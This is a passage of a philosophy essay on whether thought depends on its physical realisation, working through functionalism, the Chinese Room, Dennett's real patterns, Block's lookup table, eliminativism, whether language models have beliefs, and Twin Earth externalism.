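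Jerry Fodor's *The Language of Thought* (1975) offered a functionalist theory better suited to reasoning. He proposed that thinking is computation on inner symbols, which combine into something like sentences. On this view, to believe that 36 plus 59 is 95 is to have an inner sentence with that meaning, stored so that it guides inference and action as beliefs do. Wanting it to be true would involve the same sentence in a different role.

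The symbols have meanings, but the processes that work on them respond only to their form. Suppose someone has stored "if the train is late, the shop will be shut" and then learns that the train is late. A process that adds "Q" whenever it detects "if P then Q" together with "P" will produce the belief that the shop will be shut. The process does not have to understand trains, and it preserves truth because every inference of this form does. So a physical process can be good reasoning even though it can respond only to physical features of the symbols.

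Fodor argued that the hypothesis explains two facts about thought. People can think an unlimited number of thoughts, which would be possible if a finite stock of symbols combined by rules. And anyone who can think that Anna taught Ben can also think that Ben taught Anna, as we would expect if both thoughts use the same parts. Critics reply that a neural network might acquire these abilities through training without storing anything like a sentence. Functionalists needn't take a side, since a belief would have the same role either way at a coarse level of description. But if Fodor was right, a learner at grade 3 would need inner symbols with the right parts as well as the right overall pattern of inferences.

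### Whose account of the roles?

A functionalist has to say where the list of causes and effects that defines a mental state's role comes from. Lewis and Armstrong took it from common sense, which includes platitudes such as that people usually believe what they see. Other functionalists think scientific psychology should supply the roles, a view Block named psychofunctionalism. Lewis also differed from most functionalists in identifying the mental state with whatever occupies the role, rather than with being in some state or other that occupies it.

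Common sense requires fairly little inner detail. It includes the idea that a person can add by carrying a 1 or by rounding up and subtracting, since children learn both methods at school. But it does not specify whether the woman recalled the sum of 6 + 9 or counted on from 9, or how long she can remember a carried digit while attending to something else. If common sense sets the standard, a system that works quite differently in these respects could still share her beliefs, provided that it perceives, infers and acts in roughly the right way.

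Psychofunctionalism treats any such detail as relevant if the best psychological theory mentions it. Experiments on mental arithmetic show that people are usually slower and less accurate with larger numbers. A system that adds any two numbers equally fast and never forgets a carry therefore probably has a different functional organisation from ours, at least for addition. Block argued that neither version correctly identifies which systems have minds. Roles taken from common sense are so easy to fill that systems that seem to have no mind would count as having one, a fault he called liberalism. If the roles come from human psychology, an intelligent alien may be excluded merely because its memory works differently, which he called chauvinism.

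### Testing the premise on lobsters

The claim that physically different systems share mental states is partly a claim about nervous systems, and some of the best relevant evidence comes from a circuit of about a dozen neurons in the lobster. The circuit produces the pyloric rhythm, which drives muscles in the stomach. In the rhythm's simplest form, three groups of neurons fire bursts in a fixed sequence.

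Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated this circuit with one model neuron for each group. They used five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each of the seven connections, ranging from zero to strong enough to overwhelm the receiving cell. Trying every combination gave 20,250,000 circuits, of which 4,047,375, or 20%, produced bursts in the right order. They then applied a stricter standard, accepting a circuit only if 15 features of its rhythm, such as the length of each burst, all fell within the range typical of recordings from 99 lobsters. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total.

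The parameters of the circuits that passed varied widely. Every combination of model neurons appeared among them. Two circuits with almost identical rhythms differed at least threefold in every conductance the researchers compared. (A conductance measures how readily current flows through a membrane or a connection.) All but one of the connections took every strength tested, including zero, so some working circuits lacked a connection that others had. The remaining connection had to be weak in nearly all the working circuits, as it is in real animals.

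These were simplified models, and Prinz and colleagues noted that fewer of them might pass if they also had to respond properly to the chemicals that adjust the rhythm in a living lobster. But real circuits do vary. Goaillard, Taylor and colleagues (2009), in *Functional consequences of animal-to-animal variation in circuit parameters*, measured cells and connections within individual animals to see how they related to the working of each animal's circuit. Marder (2019) reports in *Differential Resilience to Perturbation of Circuits with Similar Performance* that experiments find two- to sixfold differences between animals in many conductances and in the activity of the related genes. As her title indicates, circuits that perform alike may also respond differently when disturbed.

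Biologists call this degeneracy, meaning that structurally different parts or arrangements do the same job. The lobster results show that different sets of physical quantities can produce the same precise pattern of activity. They give Putnam only limited support, because a stomach rhythm is not a thought and all the circuits were made of the same few types of neuron. They make it plausible that two people can carry a 1 when adding with different synaptic strengths, but they leave open whether silicon can do it.

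### Replies to the premise

Bechtel and Mundale (1997) argued in *Multiple Realizability Revisited* that the premise seems plausible because philosophers describe mental states coarsely and brain states finely. They call a person and an octopus both "hungry", but count any difference in tissue as a difference in brain state. The hunger of a person and of an octopus also differ when described as finely as their brains, since the two seek different foods in different ways. Their brains may also have relevant similarities when described as coarsely as their hunger.

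Bechtel and Mundale supported this by pointing to how neuroscientists work. Korbinian Brodmann, who mapped the human cortex in the early twentieth century, compared 55 species and used the same numbers for corresponding areas in each. Researchers regularly study vision in macaques and apply the results to people. They also average brain scans from many individuals, and Bechtel and Mundale took the patterns that remain as evidence that human brains have a great deal in common.

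The philosopher Ken Aizawa replied that multiple realisability is compatible with comparing brains across species. Carrie Figdor added that scans sometimes show different areas active in different people doing the same task, or even in one person doing it twice, and that neuroscientists call some of these cases degeneracy. Both replies seem right, though limited in scope. The success of averaging shows that brains are similar to some degree, but not whether they are similar enough for identity.

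Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro proposed a test for real cases of multiple realisation in *The Multiple Realization Book*, which Levin (2016) summarises in a review of the same title. Two things must do the same job, and the differences between them must lie in how they do it. In their example, a waiter's corkscrew, with one hinged lever, and a corkscrew with two levers both pull corks but by different mechanisms, so "corkscrew" is multiply realised. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design are merely variants.

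Many well-known examples fail this test. When researchers rerouted the visual nerves of young ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, the animals could still see, which suggested that auditory tissue can realise vision. But the rewired ferrets saw less well than normal ones, and their sight was closest to normal where the auditory tissue had reorganised to resemble visual tissue. So the function was the same only where the structure was similar. Polger and Shapiro treat memory in sea slugs, mice and people differently, dividing it into several psychological kinds, each with its own mechanism.

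The test is hard to apply. Shapiro and Polger argued in 2012 that the camera eyes of mammals and the compound eyes of insects fail it, but Godman, in her review *Polger and Shapiro's The Multiple Realization Book*, reports that the book accepts these as a real case. The lobster circuits are debatable too. A difference in the strength of a connection looks like the difference between steel and aluminium, while a missing connection looks more like a missing lever. Aizawa has defended a category of "compensatory differences", in which a change in one component offsets a change in another so that the overall result stays exactly the same. The lobster circuits fit that description well. Weiskopf (2020) argues that mechanisms of early vision in different species converge on the same functions but count as distinct by the critics' own criteria.

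None of this evidence involves machines. Polger, in *Are Sensations Still Brain Processes?*, argues that without good evidence for actual cases of multiple realisation, we lack a reason to expect that the laws of nature permit them. In *Evidence and Modality*, Polger and Shapiro add that a claim about what is possible should be harder to establish without actual cases, and is not an easy substitute for them. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that a function limits what can perform it, and that these limits appear tighter as neuroscientists learn more about what brain tissue does besides sending all-or-nothing electrical signals. Levin, however, doubts that the critics can count a silicon system as relevantly like a brain and still reject functionalism, because their "physical" kind would then be so abstract that it is hard to distinguish from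 a functional one.

The more we include in the role, therefore, the less likely multiple realisation becomes. The cash register and the woman both follow the procedure of adding digits and carrying, so that procedure can certainly be realised in more than one way. But it is far from certain that anything except a brain could fill a role that included everything human psychology might discover about her carrying, such as how it slows down when she is tired.

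### The Chinese Room

John Searle thought that a system could have the right organisation and still not think. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a book of instructions in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes in the book and passes out other shapes as it directs, and the book is so good that his answers could have come from a native speaker. But he understands no Chinese. Searle's argument runs:

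1. The man in the room does whatever a computer does when it runs the program.
2. He doesn't come to understand Chinese by doing it.
3. So running a program is not enough for understanding.

The man in Searle's Chinese room does not understand what the symbols mean, and Searle held that rules for manipulating symbols by their shape can never supply that understanding. He accepted that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a biological machine. But he thought brains produce understanding through causal powers that a program does not have merely by being a program.

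Many functionalists answer Searle's Chinese room argument by saying that the man in the room is only one part of the system. They say the whole room might understand Chinese even though he doesn't, just as a person can understand English though no single neuron does. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rulebook and apply the rules in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

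But if the man in Searle's Chinese room memorised the rules, he would have a second set of states with hardly any connection to the rest of him. If someone told him in Chinese that his coat was on fire, he would compose a suitable reply but wouldn't take the coat off. Functionalists who define mental states by their common-sense roles can agree that he doesn't understand the sentence, because understanding it would normally affect what he does. They think a system with the proper links to perception and action would be different. Searle replied that a camera and motors would only give the man more symbols to manipulate. This reply again assumes that if the man doesn't understand, the whole system doesn't either, and functionalists have no reason to grant that. The argument works better against people who think fluent answers are enough for understanding, since functionalists also require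 the right processes behind the answers.

### The case for biology

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argued that biology may matter, though mainly for consciousness. He questioned whether carrying out the right computations is enough to make something conscious. A computer's program can be separated from the hardware that runs it, but Seth argued that a brain has no such clean division, because its signalling is bound up with chemistry, timing and the work that cells do to keep themselves alive. He suggested that consciousness may depend on being a living thing that regulates its own body. He also warned against confusing consciousness with intelligence, and allowed that machines might be highly intelligent without being conscious.

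Ned Block's *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* distinguished computational roles from the biological mechanisms that fill them, such as the mixture of electrical and chemical signalling in neurons. He argued that our reasons for attributing consciousness conflict, because a sophisticated machine is a better candidate than a simple animal if the roles matter most, but a worse one if the mechanisms do. Block did not claim to know which matters more, but he thought functionalists had neglected the possibility that the mechanisms are necessary.

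Someone could accept both arguments and still hold that a machine can calculate, infer and believe. When the woman carries the 1, this makes the next digit one higher whether or not carrying feels like anything. Extending the biological case to thought requires a further premise that connects thought to consciousness. Searle later defended one, that a state counts as a thought only if it could in principle become conscious. Anyone who agrees with him, and also thinks that consciousness needs living tissue, should conclude that a machine without such tissue has no thoughts. Seth's point about the brain applies to thought more directly, because if what a brain does can't be separated from what it is made of, there may be no abstract structure to copy. This is more persuasive for moods, which hormones influence heavily, than for column addition, which people have done on paper, with gears and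 with transistors.

The functionalists' main positive argument is a thought experiment in which a brain is gradually replaced. Pylyshyn put a version of it to Searle in 1980. Suppose surgeons replace one of the woman's neurons with a chip that responds to every incoming signal exactly as the neuron did. The other neurons receive the same signals as before, so nothing else changes. The surgeons continue until only chips remain. She still adds 36 and 59 by carrying, still checks the tens column and still explains why the answer is 95. Anyone who holds that chips cannot think must say either that her thinking stopped at one particular replacement or that it faded while all her reasoning went on as before, and both are hard to believe. In 1995 David Chalmers developed a parallel argument for consciousness, in which he argued that we should reject the idea that someone's experience could fade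 while she sincerely reported that nothing had changed.

Seth has objected that such chips may be impossible. Some neurons, for example, may fire partly to deal with the waste products of their own metabolism, and a chip has no metabolism. A functionalist can answer that the chip only needs to fire at the same moments, whatever the reason. That reply is fair if firing is the only way a neuron affects its neighbours, but the more kinds of influence a neuron has, the more its replacement must resemble a neuron. The replacement argument is stronger for thought than for consciousness, because if every inference, memory and decision remains in place, it is hard to identify any part of her arithmetic that has been lost.

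### What a learner could copy

If functionalism is true, the structure behind a person's outputs is an organisation of states, and in principle a machine could have the same one. A learner would then need to reach grade 3, the same algorithm and representations, and could ignore grade 4 altogether. The lobster circuits suggest that it could also ignore a great deal of physical detail even within a single kind of tissue. Of the main theories of thought that credit people with definite inner workings, functionalism is the most favourable to a learner made of silicon. This assumes that the physical facts settle which organisation a system has, and Putnam himself remarked that everything is a probabilistic automaton under some description. (Critics of Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, have charged its developers with assuming functionalism.)

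A learner that matches a person's outputs may still not share that person's functional organisation. Imagine a second vending machine, which keeps a running total of all the money it has ever taken, minus what it has given back. It releases a bar if the total was odd before the latest coin or if that coin was worth 2 euros. Customers can't tell the two machines apart, because both give the same things for the same coins. But the first machine has only two states, while the second has a different state for every possible total. A learner that imitated the first machine perfectly might have either organisation. Putnam claimed only that similar behaviour is a reason to suspect a similar functional organisation.

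How far the learner falls short also depends on which account of the roles we accept. By the standard of common sense, a model trained on text might have the right states for arithmetic, where nearly all the relevant relations are between symbols, but the wrong ones for a belief about coats, which should connect with seeing coats and putting them on. By the standard of scientific psychology, it would also need the woman's hesitations and the limits of her memory, so a model that always gets the sum right would fail because it adds more reliably than she does.

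People also differ in their organisation, as the woman who carries and the neighbour who rounds up do, so text written by both contains the results of two procedures. To reach grade 3 for both people, a learner would have to acquire both procedures and work out from the text which one the writer was using. If it learned a single procedure for everybody, it would have the wrong structure for one of them even if it predicted every answer correctly.

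## The view that thoughts are patterns found by interpreting behaviour

Interpretivists hold that a person has a belief if it is part of the best overall interpretation of what she says and does. Identity theorists and functionalists take a belief to be a particular inner state, but for interpretivists the whole person has the belief, and no one part of her brain needs to correspond to it. Unlike behaviourists, interpretivists don't try to define beliefs one at a time, because what a belief leads someone to do depends on everything else she believes and wants. The view grew out of W. V. Quine's work on translation, and its best-known versions are Donald Davidson's and Daniel Dennett's.

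### Translating from scratch

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has learnt. A rabbit runs past and somebody says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", then tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" on various occasions and noting when people agree. Even if the guess passes every test, "gavagai" might mean "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage of a rabbit's life", because wherever there is a rabbit there are also parts and stages of one. Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of it.

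The linguist could put one finger on the rabbit's ear and another on its tail, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But he can only ask this if he has already translated some expression as "is the same as". If people say yes, he may conclude that "gavagai" means "rabbit", or equally that it means "rabbit part" and the other expression means "belongs to the same animal as". Quine argued that a translator can always adjust the translations of other expressions in this way, so two complete translation manuals could fit everything that speakers are disposed to say and still disagree about what particular sentences mean.

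He concluded that there is no fact about which manual is right, and that even a full knowledge of the speakers' brains would not supply one. This makes meaning like the grain of salt, which two descriptions fit equally well, and not like the sealed clock. The conclusion depends on Quine's premise that there is nothing more to meaning than speakers' dispositions to respond to what they can observe. Anyone who thinks that inner causes help to fix meaning will say that the linguist merely lacks data. Gareth Evans objected in 1975 that the odd translations also go wrong when words combine. A brown rabbit with a white foot has a white part, yet speakers would presumably refuse to call it a white gavagai. A determined translator can repair this by giving "white" an odd meaning too, but Evans thought such repairs leave us unable to explain how speakers understand new combinations of words. (Saul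 Kripke later raised a related doubt about whether any fact about a person settles that she means addition by "plus".)

### Davidson on interpretation and causes

Davidson extended Quine's problem from words to thoughts. His interpreter has to work out what a stranger means and what she believes at the same time, because working out either requires knowing the other. In one of his examples, a ketch sails by and a companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." The two kinds of boat differ mainly in the position of the smaller mast. The companion may have misjudged where the mast is, or he may have seen it correctly and use "yawl" to mean a ketch. If his eyesight is good and he knows about boats, the second interpretation makes better sense of his remark.

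Davidson thought interpretation always works like this. We have to assume that people are mostly right about their surroundings and mostly consistent, because otherwise any sentence could express any belief. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. When the woman with the pencil writes 85 for 36 + 59, we say she forgot to carry. We could suppose instead that she uses "+" for some operation other than addition, but forgetting to carry fits her other sums and her embarrassment when someone points to the 85.

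In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) contrasts this with Lewis's question about Karl, which was a reply to Davidson. Lewis's interpreter can use all the physical facts, including those about the brain, whereas Davidson's can use only behaviour. Chalmers adds that programmes restricted to behaviour have gradually fallen out of favour.

Davidson was nevertheless a physicalist. In "Mental Events" (1970) he defended three claims that seem to conflict:

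1. Some mental events cause physical events, and some physical events cause mental ones.
2. Whenever one event causes another, there is a strict law that covers them both.
3. There are no strict laws about mental events described in mental terms.

He reconciled them by pointing out that a law covers events only under certain descriptions. A hurricane reported on page 5 of one newspaper may cause a disaster reported on page 13 of another, although no law of nature mentions newspapers. The woman's carrying of the 1 caused her hand to move, so some strict law covers both events. But that law cannot describe the first event as carrying, since there are no strict laws in mental terms. The event must therefore also have a physical description, which makes it a physical event. Davidson called this position anomalous monism, a form of token identity without type identity.

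His case for the third claim rests on the principle of charity. Suppose a scientist proposed a strict law that anyone in neural state N believes that 36 plus 59 is 95. We could then establish the belief from a scan alone, whatever the person said or did. Davidson thought we would refuse to ascribe the belief if it made no sense given everything else about her, because we ascribe beliefs by standards of rationality that have no place in physics. This argument rules out exceptionless laws but not brain decoders like the one Tang and colleagues built, which need only a reliable correlation.

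Jaegwon Kim and others objected that if every strict law is physical, the fact that an event is a calculation seems to make no difference to what it causes. Davidson answered that events cause what they do however we describe them. His answer is consistent, but it doesn't settle the critics' question of whether she wrote 9 *because* she was carrying a 1.

### Dennett's real patterns

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, defined an intentional system as anything whose behaviour we can predict by treating it as having beliefs and desires. He called this way of predicting the intentional stance, and distinguished it from the physical stance and the design stance. We take the physical stance if we predict a chess computer's next move by following the currents in its circuits, and the design stance if we predict it from how the program works. We take the intentional stance if we assume that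 the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and then look for the best move. The intentional stance is riskier, because the computer may play badly, but it is usually the only practical method.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) considered whether beliefs are really there if the method works. He compared them to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is an abstract point rather than a part of the object, but it isn't an arbitrary invention, because it helps us describe real forces. He then offered a general test, that a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is more efficient than a full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. A series of black and white dots, for example, is random in the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's sense if nothing shorter than a full list of the dots will reproduce it.

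Suppose a strip has 128 dots, each black or white, so listing their colours takes 128 bits. The strip repeats eight black dots followed by eight white ones, except that six dots have the wrong colour. Jones describes it as regular bars with six exceptions. Brown notices that two of the exceptions are dots 40 and 80, so he adds a rule that every 40th dot has the opposite colour. His rule removes those two exceptions but creates a new one, because dot 120 already has the colour that the regular bars would give it. Both use a code that takes 4 bits for the length of a bar, 4 bits for the number of exceptions, and 7 bits for the position of each exception or the spacing in an extra rule.

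| | Jones | Brown |
|---|---|---|
| Lengths of the black and white bars | 8 bits | 8 bits |
| Whether there is an extra rule | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Spacing in the extra rule | none | 7 bits |
| Number of exceptions | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| Positions of the exceptions | 6 × 7 = 42 bits | 5 × 7 = 35 bits |
| **Total** | **55 bits** | **55 bits** |

Both descriptions are less than half as long as the list, so both patterns are real by Dennett's test. But Jones expects dot 160 to be white, and Brown expects it to be black.

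More dots might favour one of them. But suppose that every 40th dot in the rest of the strip has the opposite colour about half the time, with no pattern. Jones and Brown will both go on predicting very well, and neither can improve by copying the other. The shortest description of a very long strip would give the bars and record every 40th dot separately, without predicting it. So the data would support what the two agree on, but where they differ, there would be no general fact about who is right.

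Dennett thought that interpretations of people can be like this. In his example, Brown and Jones each have a detailed account of Ella's beliefs and desires. Both accounts predict her behaviour well but sometimes fail, not always on the same occasions. They may even disagree about whether she will kill herself. If she does, Jones can treat his failure as noise, just as Brown did when he wrongly predicted whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett allowed that evidence can refute many interpretations, but he held that two could survive indefinitely with no deeper fact to decide between them.

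Davidson had also accepted indeterminacy but thought it harmless, like the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius. Dennett objected that two interpretations of Ella can lead to different predictions about what will happen next, which switching temperature scales never does.

Fodor thought that beliefs are real only if the pattern we see in behaviour also exists, more clearly, as sentence-like structures in the brain. Dennett replied that a process can produce a pattern without containing it. He made some dot patterns by printing sharp bars and adding noise. He made others by scattering dots more thickly around certain points, then repeatedly setting small groups of neighbouring dots to their majority colour, which gradually produced edges. A careful observer could tell the results apart, but Dennett thought it could still be reasonable to describe both as bars. Belief might resemble the second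 case, with its edges looking sharp because a speaker has to choose one word or another.

Whether this is reasonable depends on which data we want to describe. If we want to describe only the woman's correct answers, "she adds" is an excellent short description. If we also want to describe her mistakes and response times, mentioning carrying may save more bits than it adds. Dennett's test could then favour one account of her procedure over another, although it tests descriptions rather than mechanisms.

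### Block's lookup table

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that converses sensibly but does not seem to think. Its programmers list every conversation that someone could type in an hour in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps as somebody's Aunt Bertha would. Each time a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It can respond sensibly to anything, but Block claimed that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process behind it. He did not require that process to be ours, and he was willing to count Martians with a different psychology as intelligent.

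Such a machine could never exist in practice. Block cited an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words and supposed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Dennett replied that the machine is not a serious possibility, because its table would be larger than the visible universe and it would have to search the table at trillions of times the speed of light. He compared Block's question to asking physicists whether something that attracts iron but lacks the inner structure of a magnet would still be a magnet. Physicists, he argued, would care much more about why the two features go together in every real case. Dennett also argued that stored answers can be a product of intelligence, as when a navigator looks up solutions that someone worked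 out in advance.

Block had already granted that the table displays its programmers' intelligence. He argued that the machine's size was irrelevant because behaviourists had made a claim about what intelligence *is*, which a merely conceivable counterexample could refute. He seems right about that claim, but Dennett's reply is a good defence of the more modest claim that nothing we could actually meet would behave like a thinker without being one. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) argues, much as Dennett does, that no machine that had merely memorised its answers could pass Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by their typed replies. *Behaviorism and psychologism* challenges Block differently, by arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, reveals its lack of intelligence.

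The appeal to size is a problem for a strict behaviourist because, as Block pointed out, requiring a thinker to avoid an explosion of stored answers places a condition on its inner processing. Block also described a machine that meets this condition by computing the path of every particle in a philosopher's body and using the result to decide what to type. He thought this machine would not be doing philosophy either. This case is less clear than the table, though, because the computation would follow all the causes and effects in the philosopher's brain.

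Even a corpus of 10 trillion (10¹³) tokens is negligible beside 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, so a language model that replies sensibly to almost anything people type must have learned some compact procedure, whatever else it has memorised. That procedure need not be the one humans use. Psychologists know of cases in which quite different processes predict the same responses.

### Eliminative materialism

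In "Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes" (1981), Paul Churchland argued that our everyday talk of propositional attitudes, such as believing or wanting that something is so, is a theory of how people work, and probably a false one. He complained that it explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness or how people learn, that it has hardly improved since the ancient Greeks, and that it fits badly with neuroscience. Chemists once explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston. When they found a better explanation, they concluded that phlogiston didn't exist, rather than identifying it with something in the new theory. Churchland expected neuroscientists to reach the same conclusion about beliefs.

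They would instead find patterns of activity across very many neurons, changing over time in ways that do not divide into sentences. Churchland described a spoken statement as a "one-dimensional projection" of a solid with four or five dimensions. On this view, activity in the woman's brain led her to write 95, but there may have been no inner item with the content that 36 plus 59 is 95.

Many philosophers have replied that the position refutes itself, because someone who asserts that there are no beliefs presumably believes what he asserts, and his words can mean something only if people have beliefs and intentions. Churchland answered by imagining a vitalist, who thinks that living things contain a vital spirit, telling someone who denies it, "If you were right, you would have no vital spirit, so you would be dead, and your words would mean nothing." The vitalist assumes that life requires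 a vital spirit, which is the point in dispute. Likewise, philosophers who make the charge of self-refutation assume that meaningful assertion requires belief. Churchland's answer shows that the charge can't quickly disprove his position, but he still has to explain what assertion is if it doesn't express belief.

A more serious difficulty is that everyday psychology works so well. Churchland himself admired its power to predict people. Dennett argued that a complete neural description would predict more but might be so cumbersome that it hardly improved on the raw data. He also argued that nobody has good grounds for betting on a rival that is both compact and better. Lewis's account of mental terms tolerates some false platitudes, which suggests that everyday psychology could be wrong about sleep and learning and still pick out real beliefs. How much error to tolerate depends partly on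 how we decide to use the word "belief".

### Do language models have beliefs?

Interpretivism makes this question unusually easy to investigate, because the evidence is mostly observable behaviour. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2024) pointed out that when a model invents a name for a new thing and goes on using it correctly, this is easy to explain if the model has beliefs and intentions. They added that an interpretivist can accept this without claiming that the model is conscious. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever went further in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They started from ordinary observations, such as that a chatbot answers questions, and reasoned that answering requires knowledge and knowledge requires belief. They concluded that advanced models have beliefs, desires and intentions in the full sense. Someone who doubts this conclusion will probably doubt that the chatbot answers questions,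 and say that it only produces what would be an answer if a person had written it.

Buckner, in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, rejects such conclusions for "pure" language models, which are trained only to predict text. Following Block, he holds that imitating the verbal signs of a mental capacity is different from having it. But much of his evidence is behavioural. If a user keeps telling such a model that it is wrong, it may switch back and forth between opposite opinions, firmly endorsing each. It has learnt from millions of writers, and Buckner calls the result an "agent smoothie". A follower of Dennett could agree with him here, since such a model can't be compactly described as one believer with settled opinions. Buckner allows that his description may not fit more recent systems, to which developers have added hidden instructions, memory and other components. An interpreter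 may also be able to ascribe a fairly stable set of beliefs once a prompt has fixed which character the model writes as.

Chalmers proposes examining the internal workings of an AI system to explain it in terms of its attitudes to propositions, an approach he calls propositional interpretability. Knowing which concepts are active in the system is not enough, because it matters greatly whether the system believes a disaster has happened or has one as a goal. His long-term aim is a "thought log", a running record of a system's most relevant beliefs, goals and probabilities. Lewis could only imagine knowing everything physical about Karl, but researchers have nearly complete access to a neural network's computations. To work out the network's attitudes from these computations, they would also need a theory of what gives inner states their content, and Chalmers admits that nobody has a complete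 one.

One experiment he discusses illustrates the difficulty. Meng and colleagues located activity in the model GPT-J that mattered for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They then altered the model so that it answered "Rome", and it also began advising people to fly to Rome to see the tower. Although this looks like a change of belief, when researchers gave an edited model the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "The Eiffel Tower". A person who believed that the tower was in Rome could normally name the city when given the tower and the tower when given the city, so the model showed at best a patchy version of the pattern.

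Chalmers makes some concessions to the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland. He expects that researchers may have to replace belief and desire with more precise categories, and he is willing to speak of "generalized" attitudes that do not require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal. Defining attitudes this broadly avoids some disputes, but it also means that finding them in a model would not show that it thinks as people do.

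### What a perfect mimic would have missed

A learner at grade 2 responds to everything exactly as the woman would. For Dennett, it has missed little about what she believes, because her beliefs are a pattern in her dispositions and it has reproduced all of those dispositions. It might do addition differently, but that is a difference in design, and he would not expect every such difference to matter to belief. A learner that matches only her writing has just part of the pattern, because her dispositions also include what she does. If two interpretations of her are equally good, researchers should not expect to find out which is correct by examining the learner.

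For Davidson, it would matter how the learner acquired its responses, because he held that what our words and thoughts are about depends partly on what caused us to learn and use them. In a 1990 essay on Turing's test, he argued that a judge cannot tell from typed answers alone what a machine means, if it means anything. The woman learnt the word "rabbit" partly through contact with rabbits, but a learner trained on her writing would have encountered only the word.

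Churchland holds that the only structure to find is neural, so an AI that matches a person's sentences might still miss nearly all of it. If each sentence is like the shadow of a higher-dimensional solid, many different solids could cast the same shadow. Many shadows cast from different angles would narrow the possibilities, but how far depends on how much of the brain's activity affects what a person writes.

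## The view that thoughts depend on the world outside the head

Content externalism is the view that what someone is thinking depends partly on things outside her, such as the substances around her or the way other people use her words. On this view, two people could be alike in every inner respect and still think different things. Externalists need not be dualists, because these outside things are part of the physical world too.

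### Twin Earth and the arthritis patient

In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is not H₂O but a compound he called XYZ. It looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst. In 1750, when no chemist on either planet could tell the two liquids apart, Oscar lives on Earth and his exact double lives on Twin Earth. Each points to a glass at home and says "That's water." Putnam held that Oscar's word refers to H₂O and his double's to XYZ, though nothing in their heads differs. If someone secretly brought Oscar a glass of XYZ and he called it water, he would be wrong. (Human bodies contain a lot of water, so the two men could not really be exact doubles, but the example works equally well with a substance that bodies don't contain.)

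Putnam's conclusion was about the meanings of words. Tyler Burge and others extended it to thoughts, since Oscar's belief and his double's are true in different circumstances. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that chemists discovered what water was and did not redefine the word. They are answering the objection that in 1750 "water" meant any watery liquid, and that its meaning changed when chemists found the formula. Their answer seems right about the chemists, but ordinary judgements are less uniform than Putnam supposed. Kevin Tobia, George Newman and Joshua Knobe reported in 2020 that people often count a watery liquid with a different formula as water in one sense and not in another.

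Burge's "Individualism and the Mental" (1979) uses an everyday example. A man has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it, such as that it makes his wrists ache. He comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh, but accepts his doctor's correction that arthritis affects only the joints. Burge then supposes that the same man, with the same inner history, had lived in a community where doctors used "arthritis" for a wider range of complaints, including the one in his thigh. There he would have been right about his thigh, but none of his beliefs would have been about arthritis, because his word would have stood for something else.

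An internalist can say that the patient had his own, wider notion and was mistaken only about a word. Burge replied that the patient gives up his worry when the doctor corrects him, and doesn't insist that he was right about what he meant. Burge conceded that some mistakes are too large for us to credit the speaker with the usual concept. If a man uses "orangutan" for a fruit drink, for example, we don't conclude that he has a belief about apes.

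The argument also applies to arithmetic, where differences in chemistry are irrelevant. Mathematicians now exclude 1 from the primes, but some used to include it, and D. N. Lehmer's 1914 list of primes starts with 1. Suppose a pupil today and a pupil two centuries ago are in the same inner state, and both write that 1 is prime. On Burge's view, today's pupil has a false belief about the primes, while the earlier pupil, if his teachers counted 1 as prime, has a true belief about a slightly different set of numbers.

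### Consequences for the identity theory

Oscar and his double are in the same kind of brain state but have different beliefs. So if we sort beliefs by their content, a kind of belief cannot simply be a kind of brain state. An identity theorist could answer the problem of multiple realisability by describing brains more abstractly, but no description of Oscar's brain, however abstract or detailed, will distinguish him from his double. Functionalists face the same problem if they define beliefs only by causes and effects inside the head.

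Burge thought that externalism also refuted token identity. The event in Oscar's brain could have happened on Twin Earth, where it would have accompanied a thought about XYZ. But Burge argued that Oscar's thought about water could not have had different content and still been the same thought. If both claims are true, the thought and the brain event are two different things.

Davidson answered in 1987 by comparing thoughts to sunburn. Red skin is sunburn only if the sun caused it, even though something else could leave the skin in exactly the same condition. Sunburn is still just a condition of the skin. Likewise, a thought could be a brain event that we describe partly by its causes. This answer works if a brain event that is a thought about water could have occurred without being about water, as the same skin condition could have occurred without being sunburn. Burge denies this, because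 he takes a thought's content to be what makes it the thought it is. A physicalist who agrees with Davidson can therefore keep token identity, the claim that each thought is a brain event, but has to accept that what happens in the brain does not by itself determine the thought's content.

### Narrow content and wider states

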